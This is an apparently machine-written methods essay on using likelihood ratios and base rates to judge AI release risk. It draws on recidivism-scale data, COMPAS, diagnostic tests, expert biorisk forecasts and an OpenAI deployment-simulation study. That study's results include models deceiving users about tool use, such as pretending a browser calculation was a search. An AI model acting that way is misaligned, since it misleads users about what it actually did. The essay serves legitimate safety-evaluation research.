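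Both ratios are correct, but they support different decisions. The calendar ratio can help forecast next year's harm if high-scoring models will again be the most popular. An assessor should use the query-based ratio for a restricted release in which every model has the same small number of users.

Other fields measure risk by exposure. Abraham and colleagues divide autonomous-vehicle incidents by miles driven, using figures from California's vehicle regulator. For deepfakes, which have no equivalent record, they estimate use from the popularity of open-source software on GitHub, a much weaker measure. For AI agents, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counts attempts and treats an agent that exhausts its budget as censored.

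Some queries add much more exposure than others, though. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If one query in 10,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to harm and every other query has a 1-in-a-billion chance, the rare queries cause about 99% of the harm. A small rise in the number of skilled attackers would then increase risk much more than a doubling of ordinary use.

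For misuse, the follow-up window is therefore better measured in attempts at the dangerous task than in total queries, if the developer can identify those attempts. The assessor should count attempts with and without relevant tools separately, since a model that can run code can help an attacker more than one that can only answer questions. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes harms such as emotional dependence as building up over months of interaction. For these harms, the number of months each person has used the model would be more informative than the total number of queries.

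## Testing stability against recorded outcomes

Causal reasoning can suggest whether the likelihood ratio or the risk at a given score is more likely to stay constant across populations, but only recorded outcomes can show which one does. The test requires scores and outcomes from several populations with different base rates. AI evaluation has almost no such records, but researchers who study recidivism (whether offenders commit new crimes) have collected them for decades and have argued about the same question.

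### How to run the test

For each population, the assessor calculates the base rate, the LR of each score or range of scores, and the risk at that score. Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

log odds of harm at the score = log LR + log odds of harm overall

Each population is one point on a graph, with the overall log odds on the horizontal axis and the log odds at a chosen score on the vertical axis. The points lie on a line with a slope of 1 if the LR is constant, and on a flat line if the risk at that score is constant. A slope between 0 and 1 means that both change. In Brenner and Gefeller's model, the slope for a score of exactly zero is about 0.2.

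All the populations need the same definition of harm, the same follow-up window and equally thorough records. Their base rates also have to differ clearly, because otherwise a constant likelihood ratio and a constant risk predict the same outcomes.

In small populations, a few extra harms occurring by chance among units with the chosen score also raise both the risk at that score and the base rate, because the two axes share data. This creates a slope even when the true risks are equal. The assessor can avoid this by plotting the risk after a positive result against the risk after a negative one, since no unit belongs to both groups. The slope is again 1 if LR+ and LR− are both constant, while all the points coincide, apart from chance variation, if both risks are constant.

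### The dispute over Static-99

Static-99 is a ten-item scale for men convicted of sexual offences. Its published tables give the share of men at each score who reoffended within a stated period. In *Stability of the interpretative risk percentages for the RRASOR and Static-99* (2004), Doren examined these percentages for Static-99 and for RRASOR, one of the two older scales used to build Static-99. He reported that the five-year risk at each score was stable even though the samples had different base rates.

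If Doren was right, the LRs must have changed, because the ratio and the risk cannot both stay constant when base rates differ.

Mossman (2006), in *Another Look at Interpreting Risk Categories*, objected to Doren's suggestion that evaluators could use the published percentages regardless of local base rates. He thought it reasonable to expect a proven scale to rank people well in a new population, but he warned against turning a score into a probability without knowing that population's base rate and how the scale performs there.

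Knowing the base rate is not enough either. Bayes' rule is exact within a single set of data, but Harris and Rice (2013), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, complained that some commentators also applied it between studies, as if the base rate in one study determined the risks in another. Examples from their research suggested this assumption is generally unwarranted. They considered whether it holds to be an empirical question that nobody had addressed.

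Later data counted against Doren's conclusion. *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined 23 samples, totalling 8,106 men. The scales ranked men about equally well in every study, but the risk at each score varied widely between studies, by more than chance could explain. Such variation is easy to miss in small samples. If 10 of 100 men with a given score reoffend, the 95% interval for the risk is 5% to 18%, so even a doubling of the risk between two samples of that size could go unnoticed.

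### Stable ranking in similar samples

Lee and Hanson (2021), in *Updated 5-Year and New 10-Year Sexual Recidivism Rate Norms for Static-99R*, ran a more controlled version of the test. Static-99R is a revision of Static-99 that treats age differently. They used only "routine" samples, which are roughly random selections from a correctional system, and a fixed follow-up period. Twelve samples with 7,224 men provided five-year results, and six samples with 1,599 men provided ten-year results. In each sample, they modelled

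log odds of reoffending = B0 + B1 × (score − 2)

where B0 gives the risk at a score of 2, the median, and B1 is how much each additional point raises the log odds. They expected B0 to vary between samples and B1 to stay stable. The results supported both hypotheses. B0 varied by a statistically significant amount, while B1 varied no more than chance would produce.

Lee and Hanson use "base rate" to mean the risk at a score of 2, which was 4.58% at five years and 7.20% at ten. The overall five-year rate in these samples was closer to 7%, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021). An assessor who used 4.58% as the base rate in Bayes' rule would start from odds about a third too low.

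The variation in B0 is evidence that the risk at a given score differs between samples, even samples that researchers had chosen to be similar. A stable B1 does not establish that the LRs are constant. Suppose the odds of reoffending at every score are twice as high in one sample as in another, but the men in the first sample tend to have lower scores, so the overall rates are equal. B1 is the same in both samples, but the LR of every score is twice as high in the first. For the LRs to stay constant, B0 has to change by the same amount as the log odds of reoffending in the whole sample.

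### When neither quantity stays constant

Researchers have also studied "high-risk/need" samples, made up of men who had already been selected for reasons that the scale does not measure. The *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives separate five-year risks for routine and high-risk/need samples. The last column of the next table shows the odds in the high-risk/need samples divided by the odds in the routine samples.

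| Static-99R score | Risk, routine samples | Risk, high-risk/need samples | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.4% | 1.0 |

Testing stability with these figures does not require the base rates. If each score had the same LR in both kinds of sample, a higher base rate would multiply the odds by the same factor at every score, so all the entries in the last column would be equal. If each score carried the same risk in both, every entry would be 1. The entries instead fall from 3.4 to 1.0, so at least some of the LRs and most of the risks must differ between the two kinds of sample.

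Assuming constant likelihood ratios could cause a large error. An evaluator might learn that the odds at a score of 2 are 2.6 times as high in the high-risk/need samples and apply the same factor to the odds at a score of 10. They would then estimate the risk at 71%, while the workbook's figure is 48%.

The decline in the last column looks smoother than the underlying data, because both sets of risks come from fitted curves and few men score as high as 10. But *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* (Hanson, Thornton and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pattern in 21 studies with 8,805 men. Five-year rates in routine and high-risk/need samples differed consistently at low and moderate scores, but not meaningfully at high scores.

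Helmus reports that the most likely explanation is dynamic risk factors, which can change over time and which Static-99R leaves out. If two men both score 2, the one a court or clinic has singled out as high-risk probably has more of these factors. Similarly, if regulators collected records only from AI deployments that had already drawn complaints, the risk at a low score would probably be higher in those records than among deployments in general. A high-scoring deployment might already be so risky that the complaints added little information.

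Many decisions only require ranking people by risk, and Helmus points out that this is enough to decide who should get treatment or closer supervision first. But about 20 US states allow authorities to detain people after their sentences end, often under a legal test that implies an absolute level of risk, such as "more likely than not". Helmus finds it ironic that such a severe decision relies most on the least reliable figure the scales produce, the estimate of absolute risk. The decision to release an AI model also depends on absolute risk if the developer has to show that the chance of severe harm is below some limit.

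### Differences in how people record harm

Some of the variation in recidivism rates could come from how reoffending was recorded rather than from differences between the men. *Alice In Actuarial-Land* (Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues, 2010) reports that 13 of the samples for Static-99 counted criminal charges as reoffending, while 15 counted only convictions, which are less common. It also describes a hypothetical 62-year-old man whose five-year risk on Static-99R ranges from 8.7% to 20.1%, depending on which sample an evaluator compares him with.

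Incomplete records can make an LR look constant when we don't know whether it is. In the workbook, 7.6% of men score 6 or more. Combining its distribution of scores with the five-year risks for routine samples gives a base rate of 6.5%. With a cut-off of 6, LR+ is 4.2 and the risk after a positive result is 23%. If men in another country behaved identically but the authorities there recorded only half of all reoffences, whatever the man's score, LR+ would appear to be 3.8 and the risk 11%. An assessor comparing the two countries would see a nearly constant ratio and an unstable risk.

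Mixed definitions make the published rates hard to interpret, as Sreenivasan and colleagues say, but Helmus reports that differences in recidivism criteria, year of release and type of offence did not meaningfully explain the variation. Records of AI harm are likely to differ more than criminal records, because countries and developers have no common definition of an incident. An assessor should therefore compare likelihood ratios only after checking how completely each population's harms were recorded.

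### The COMPAS data

The two main quantities also behave differently in data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* tested whether the tool was biased against certain groups. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an analysis of these data, gives the error rates and risks below for a two-year window, and the LRs follow from them.

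| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 39.4% | 51.4% |
| Sensitivity | 52.3% | 72.0% |
| False-positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% |
| LR+ | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| LR− | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Risk after a positive result | 59.1% | 63.0% |
| Risk after a negative result | 28.8% | 35.0% |

LR+ differs considerably between the groups, while the risk after a positive result is similar. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) shows that the gap in error rates results directly from using a tool with no predictive bias in groups with different base rates. Here, a tool has no predictive bias if the same score carries the same risk in both groups.

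The risks are not exactly equal, however, so the two assumptions can be compared by how well they predict. Suppose an assessor had outcome data only for White defendants and knew the base rate for Black defendants. After a positive result, assuming a constant LR+ would give Black defendants a predicted risk of 70%, which is 7 percentage points too high. Assuming a constant risk would give 59%, which is 4 points too low. After a negative result, the true risk is 35%. A constant LR− gives 40% and a constant risk gives 29%, so assuming a constant ratio is slightly more accurate. On the graph described above, the slope is 0.34 for positive results and 0.59 for negative ones. Neither assumption holds exactly in these data, and two groups are too few to establish a general pattern.

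*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changed the risks after positive and negative results but had little effect on the error rates, and so on the LRs. For a test with an LR+ of 2, the mistake would raise the risk after a positive result from 53% to 62%. If the mistake raised the odds by a similar factor for Black and White defendants, the slopes of 0.34 and 0.59 would hardly change.

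### Violence among people rated high-risk

In 2014, a research team asked whether a "high-risk" label corresponds to a similar rate of violence everywhere. They collected 57 samples with 13,045 people from 13 countries, covering eight widely used scales. The median rate of violence among people rated high-risk was 12.9% a year, but in half of the samples the rate was below 6.5% or above 19.0%. Chance explained little of this variation. The annual rates are rough because the team divided each total by the length of follow-up, which ranged from less than a month to 16 years, and violence may not occur at a steady rate.

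The team also tested whether the rate of violence among high-risk people rose with the general level. To avoid counting anyone twice, they measured the general level by the rate among everyone not rated high-risk. For each percentage point that rate rose, the odds of violence in the high-risk group rose by 7%, after adjustment for follow-up time and other factors.

If LR+ and LR− are both constant, the odds in the two groups rise by the same factor. When the rate among the other people rises from 20% to 21%, their odds rise by 6.3%, which is close to the observed 7%. Their odds rise by 11% when the rate goes from 10% to 11%, but by only 4% when it goes from 40% to 41%. The result therefore counts against constant risks and is roughly what constant LRs would produce if the rates among the other people were typically near 20%. It does not establish constant LRs, because the odds in the high-risk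 group also differed with the type of scale and the share of men in the sample.

### Good ranking does not give a ratio

Most studies of recidivism scales report only the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a scale ranks people by risk. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 studies of a scale for predicting violence, with 3,932 participants in total. The pooled AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. For violence, the variation between studies was no greater than chance would produce, and separating short follow-ups from long ones made little difference to the pooled values. But two studies found that the scale did not predict violence inside institutions.

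An AUC of 0.72 can correspond to very different LRs. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a cut-off that flags half of the people who do not reoffend has an LR+ of 1.6. The LR+ rises to 3.2 if the cut-off flags 10% of them and to 6.7 if it flags 1%. Even with a fixed cut-off, LR+ can fall while the AUC stays the same, as in the earlier example of rising test scores.

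Au and colleagues had planned to summarise calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, but too few studies reported it. They rated all 15 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers analysed and reported their data. Follow-up ranged from 28 days to almost 18 years, and the studies differed on whether sexual offences counted as violence. A consistent AUC is therefore some evidence that the scale ranks people similarly well in different places, but it is not evidence that an LR or risk percentage from one place applies in another.

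Van Amsterdam's comparison of prediction models for heart disease also does not directly test whether LRs stay constant. When researchers retested published models on new patients, the AUC tended to change more for models that predict future disease than for models that diagnose existing disease. This supports his causal framework, which suggests such a difference.

Researchers often cannot obtain the counts they need to calculate likelihood ratios. *The key role of base rates* (2025) reviewed four recidivism scales and found that studies often left out the information needed to calculate sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Only 24 of the 96 studies could be included in the meta-analysis. The review then combined the pooled accuracy figures with base rates from different countries and periods. For sexual offences, the risk after a positive result ranged from 3.2% to 13.3%.

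That range shows how much the base rate matters if sensitivity and specificity are constant. The calculation assumes that they are constant, so it cannot test whether they are. Researchers could test this by comparing each modelled risk with the reoffending later recorded in that country.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

The closest AI equivalent to these follow-up studies is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. An AI grader then counted how often the new replies contained various kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model. The study covers about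 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

They compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave. In the nine categories where both methods applied, 13 rates changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six failures concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any model and so could not indicate a change.

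The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast correlates well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the nine categories and the newest model, GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.92 for the simulation and 0.88 for assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

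On the main statistical test, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. It did better for 11 of 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

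Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as how tools behave. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single release was greater than the median change from one release to the next, so a single rate for a model can be out of date within weeks. OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a release.

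The researchers registered their forecasts in advance, which few evaluators do. However, they revised the method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, and corrected two errors after seeing them. The corrections weakened the evidence that the simulation beats challenging prompts, and the researchers say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

### An LR from the OpenAI data

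The simulation forecasts a per-trial harm rate, not an LR, but the published forecasts allow a small version of the test with a different unit. Each unit is one of the nine comparable categories in one release. The outcome is any rise in that category's real rate, and a positive result is a forecast that the rate would rise.

| Release | Categories that rose | Of these, forecast to rise | Categories that fell | Of these, forecast to rise | LR+ |
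|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | undefined |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | infinite |
| All three | 14 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 4.2 |

The same calculation for challenging prompts gives an overall LR+ of 1.7, so the simulation seems more informative. But the simulation's 95% interval is 1.1 to 16, and the true uncertainty is larger because rates within one release may rise or fall together. The three separate rows contain far too little data to show whether the ratio is stable.

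These records also have limits that more data of the same kind would not remove. The same AI grader labelled the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour it systematically overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecasts would look more accurate than they are. The conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT use and excluded business customers and software developers who access the models directly. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, so the forecasts' accuracy depends on how similar the old and new conversations are.

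The study's main limitation is that it measures only misbehaviour frequent enough to be counted. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. Success at forecasting hateful replies does not show that a test score can predict an attack on critical infrastructure.

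### Why the incidents of 2026 do not yet give a ratio

The AI security incidents of 2026 are more serious than most of the misbehaviour in OpenAI's study. Looking up how the models involved had scored on their evaluations would give at best an estimate of sensitivity, which is only one part of an LR. If five independent incidents all involved models that had tested positive, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, but its 95% interval would start at 48%.

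The false-positive rate would be unknown, because nobody has a matching count of harmless deployments with their scores. With a sensitivity of 100%, LR+ would be 1.1 if 90% of harmless deployments had tested positive, but 10 if 10% had. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because developers and the public watch the most capable models most closely. This would make a positive result look more predictive than it is.

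In some cases, the test itself caused the incident. The harm is real, but it does not show that the score predicted what would happen after release. Developers also run more dangerous tests on models that score high, which can by itself produce a correlation between scores and incidents. Suppose 100 high-scoring models each go through ten risky tests and 100 low-scoring models each go through one, and every test has a 1% chance of causing an incident. About 9.6% of the high-scoring models and 1% of the others would then have an incident. LR+ would be 1.9, even though every model has the same risk in each test. An assessor should record incidents that occur during testing separately and start the follow-up window only when testing ends.

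A usable record would list every deployment of a specified kind, including those in which no harm occurred. For each deployment, it would give the exact model version, the evaluation score, the safeguards, the amount of use, and whether a defined harm occurred within the observation period. The test requires different populations, so several developers would have to keep such records in the same way.

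The number of deployments developers would need for this test depends mainly on how common the harm is. In the earlier example of two populations, the predicted risk after a positive result in the new population was 34% if LR+ stayed constant and 18% if the risk itself stayed constant. If the original figures were known exactly, about 50 deployments with positive results in the new population would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If harm were a thousand times rarer in both populations, it would take about 38,000. Developers could run the test soon for common misbehaviour, but they may never have enough cases for severe harm.

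## Reporting the ratio and using it in a decision

For severe harms, evaluators will probably have to publish likelihood ratios before anyone has confirmed that they hold across populations. Readers can judge such a ratio only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. To act on it, they also need a base rate and a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A short reporting form

The form below describes an invented evaluation of hacking ability. The counts come from the earlier set of 100 reference models.

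| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A team of professional security testers uses the model to break into a defended test network and copy a marked file |
| Unit | One exact model version, with its usual tools and no safeguards |
| Comparison group | Models with which equally skilled teams tried for the same time and failed |
| Window | Six months from the evaluation |
| Elicitation | Ten attempts per task with a fixed token budget; reviewers read logs without knowing which models were dangerous |
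| Threshold | 12 of 20 hacking tasks solved, fixed before testing |
| Counts | 8 of 10 models with the outcome tested positive, and 9 of 90 without it |
| Likelihood ratios | LR+ 8 (95% interval 4 to 16); LR− 0.22 (0.06 to 0.77) |
| Populations checked | One set of 100 models from six developers. For models close to the line, LR+ was 1.9 and LR− 0.68. No check on newer models |

In the rest of this section, a model is dangerous if a team succeeds with it and harmless if no team does.

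The counts are the most useful entry, because readers can use them to recalculate the ratios and their intervals. They do not provide a base rate, however, because the evaluator deliberately included dangerous models. That is why a tenth of the reference models are dangerous, and the share among next year's releases could be very different.

Kaur's preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a longer template with 22 rows for tests that find nothing harmful. It has no row for a follow-up window, since it concerns harmful outputs during the test, but its definition of a trial is stricter. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last answer, they count as one trial. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the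 nine reported how strongly results within a group of prompts agreed. Developers already have most of these numbers, so the main obstacle is whether they are willing to publish them.

### Why a stable ratio does not give a stable risk

Even if the ratio in the form holds in every population, the risk after a positive result still depends on the base rate. This table shows how, using the estimated ratio and both ends of its interval.

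| Base rate | Risk if LR+ is 4 | Risk if LR+ is 8 | Risk if LR+ is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% | 64% |

The risk runs from 0.4% to 64%, and the base rate accounts for 77% of that range when it is measured in log odds. Raising the base rate from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the prior odds by 111, while the interval for the likelihood ratio spans only a factor of four.

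More reference models would therefore help little when the base rate is very uncertain. With 270 more harmless models, the interval for LR+ would be 5.2 to 12.4, as calculated earlier. At a base rate of 1%, the risk would then be between 5% and 11% instead of between 4% and 14%. This improvement is small compared with the difference in risk between a base rate of 0.1% and one of 10%.

The published result should include a table like this one. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends giving a few examples of prior odds with the posterior odds that follow, partly so that readers can see that the ratio and the odds are different.

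### When to restrict a model

A developer or regulator has to turn the risk into a choice. Restricting a harmless model wastes its benefits, and releasing a dangerous one without restrictions may lead to severe harm. The expected cost of release is higher when

P(dangerous | result) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | result) × cost of a needless restriction

Let L be the cost of missing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a needless restriction. Dividing both sides by P(harmless | result) and by the cost of a miss gives posterior odds on the left and 1/L on the right. The rule is therefore to restrict when

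prior odds × LR > 1/L

Doctors can use the same rule to decide on treatment. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats patients whose risk is 5% or more implicitly judges an untreated disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

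If L is 100, the developer should restrict the model only if the odds exceed 0.01, which is a risk of just under 1%. With an LR+ of 8 and a base rate of 0.1%, the odds after a positive result are 0.008, so the developer should release the model. With a base rate of 1%, the odds are 0.081, so the developer should restrict it.

At a base rate of 1%, however, the prior odds are 0.0101, which already exceeds the limit, so without a test the developer should restrict every model. The test is useful there because a negative result lowers the odds to 0.0022 and justifies a release. The next table gives the total loss under three policies for 10,000 models, with one needless restriction as the unit.

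| Base rate | Restrict none | Restrict all | Restrict those that test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 1,199 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 2,990 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 9,000 | 20,900 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, acting on the test is worse than ignoring it, because the 999 needless restrictions outweigh the eight dangerous models it catches. At 10%, the test misses too many dangerous models for a negative result to justify release. The test should change what the developer does only when the base rate is between about 0.125% and 4.3%.

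The uncertainty in the ratio matters near the ends of that range. At a base rate of 0.1%, the developer should restrict after a positive result if LR+ is above 10. The interval runs from 4 to 16, so data from more reference models could change the decision. At a base rate of 1%, the developer should restrict after a positive result for every value in the interval.

L has to refer to the same outcome as the likelihood ratio. The form defines danger as a capability, so L has to include the chance that a capable model goes on to cause harm. If 2% of capable models would do so, and the harm is 5,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, then L is 0.02 × 5,000, or 100. If a restriction would prevent only half of the harm, L falls to 50, because restricting a capable model does half as much good.

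For a mass-casualty harm, L could be far above 100. With an L of 10,000 and a base rate of 0.1%, the odds after a negative result are 0.00022, still more than twice the limit of 0.0001. Kaur uses the rule in this direction, to find how strong a clean result has to be before it justifies release:

LR of the clean result ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Here the ratio would have to be below 0.1, but this test's ratio is 0.22, so the developer would need a more sensitive test or safeguards strong enough to reduce L.

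A fixed score threshold doesn't show the base rate or the value of L it depends on. In the earlier example of rising scores, dangerous models had a mean score of 1 and harmless ones a mean of 0. With L at 100, the rule sets the threshold at 2.8 if the base rate is 0.1% and at 0.5 if it is 1%. A developer who keeps the same threshold while the base rate rises accepts more risk, perhaps unintentionally. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises the industry's yes-or-no cut-offs on related grounds, because they give no probabilities and are hard to update as evidence arrives.

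Nobody can calculate L from test data. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the corresponding ratio in medicine varies between clinicians and between patients. A patient at least bears the consequences of the choice, but Jackson and colleagues point out that most of the people AI cyberattacks would harm do not control the technology. They call defining intolerable risk a "societal, not statistical, challenge". An evaluator should therefore publish the likelihood ratio without building L into it, and whoever sets L should publish its value too.

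### Base rates from experts

Because so few harms have been recorded, the base rate will often come from expert judgment. The most relevant example is a 2025 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

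These two forecasts seem to give a likelihood ratio (LR). As shown earlier, an LR equals the odds of harm given a result divided by the overall odds of harm. The odds are 0.0152 with the capability and 0.0030 overall, so the LR is 5.1. This calculation is valid only if the 0.3% forecast averages over worlds with and without the capability. A chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* labels the baseline "unconditionally", which supports that reading.

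If 0.3% had instead been the forecast without the capability, 5.1 would be LR+ divided by LR−. To calculate each ratio separately, an assessor would also need the forecasters' probability that AI would have the capability. If that probability were 10%, the overall risk would be 0.42% and LR+ would be 3.6. If the probability were 50%, LR+ would be 1.7.

The ratio of two group medians can also differ from the ratio that most experts have in mind. Suppose one expert's risk estimate rises from 0.01% to 1% when they assume the capability is present, another's from 0.3% to 0.4% and a third's from 2% to 2.2%. The median rises from 0.3% to 1%, which implies an LR of 3.4, but two of the three experts have an LR below 1.4. An assessor should calculate each expert's ratio before summarising.

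The forecasts also use a different unit, the whole world in a given year, so the LR of 5.1 describes how much the odds would change if AI in general reached this level. A developer can't use it to work out how much one more positive result should change the odds for one model. Likewise, the 0.3% is not the share of models that are dangerous.

Most participants in the first survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Those who trusted their own conditional forecasts should then have raised their estimates towards 1.5%. Later that year, a second survey asked 77 forecasters about much the same risk, before they knew the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Their median forecast was still 0.3%, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The comparison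 is loose, since the second survey also counted outbreaks with $1 trillion in damages and had a different mix of participants. Still, it gives little reason to rely on conditional forecasts to predict what people will believe once the condition is met.

The forecasters erred in the other direction about the laboratory trial. Their median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. After seeing the results, 65 of them answered again, and the median risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This implies an LR of about 0.67 for the trial result, although seeing each other's forecasts may also have contributed to the fall.

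The forecasters' disagreement matters more for a decision. In the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. If experts disagreed this much about the share of dangerous models, an LR+ of 8 would give risks from 0.04% to 7.5%. With L at 100, the decision would depend on which experts the developer believed. Reporting only the median would hide this disagreement, so the assessor should report the quartiles and say which base rates would change the decision.

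Before anyone sees the result, the assessor should also ask the experts to estimate the share of dangerous models among comparable releases. An expert who has heard that a model scored high will probably include the score in their estimate, and multiplying that estimate by LR+ would count the score twice.

Expert forecasts can also inform L. In the 2025 study, the median forecast risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline, but a developer deciding on its own safeguards could not attribute the whole effect to them.

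### Combining evaluations

Developers rarely rely on one test. Suppose the hacking evaluation is test A, and test B, on a different set of tasks, also has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If a model tests positive on both, developers can multiply the two LRs of 8 and report an LR of 64 only if the tests are independent within each outcome group. Among dangerous models, a positive result on test A must not change the probability of a positive result on test B, and the same must hold among harmless models.

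Imagine instead that test B flags 95% of the dangerous models that test A flagged, and 60% of the harmless ones. The combined ratio is

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.60) = 0.76 / 0.06 ≈ 12.7

Test B multiplies the odds by 1.6 instead of 8. At a base rate of 10%, the risk after positive results on both tests is 58%, while an LR of 64 would have given 88%. The next table covers every combination of results, with 1,000 models in each outcome group.

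| Results | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Actual LR | LR assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 760 | 60 | 12.7 | 64 |
| One positive, one negative | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Both negative | 160 | 860 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the two tests' ratios is probably most dangerous when both results are negative. Test A alone gives an LR− of 0.22, and a clean result on test B lowers it only to 0.19. A developer who multiplied would report 0.05, overstating the reassurance almost fourfold. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when tests depend positively on each other, test B becomes less sensitive among cases that test A missed. In this example, test B's sensitivity falls from 80% to 20%.

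Real data show errors of this size. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of two stool tests for each of 1,309 patients with symptoms of bowel cancer. Both tests missed one of the 10 patients with cancer. Both were positive in 8 of the 10 and in 63 of the 1,299 patients without cancer, so the LR for two positives is 16.5. Multiplying the two tests' separate LRs gives about 85. The risk of cancer after two positives was 11%, but the multiplied LR would have put it at about 40%. With only ten cancers the combined LR is imprecise, but the upper end of its 95% interval is about 24, well below 85.

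AI tests probably depend on each other too. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

The correlation of 0.79 across all models suggests dependence, but it doesn't show whether scores are independent within each outcome group, as multiplying likelihood ratios requires. Capable models tend to do well on everything, which alone can make tests correlate. If half of all models were dangerous, tests A and B would have a correlation of 0.49 even if they were independent within each group. The benchmarks also measured academic knowledge and paid work, not dangerous capabilities, and some configurations were the same model with a different effort setting. Even so, the correlation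 is high enough that an evaluator should not assume independence without evidence.

The best evidence is a joint count, in which the evaluator runs both tests on the same reference models and counts each combination of results, as in the table. If the two tests come from separate studies, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. Without joint data for tests A and B, any non-negative dependence between them is possible, so the LR for two positives could be anywhere from 6.4 to 80.

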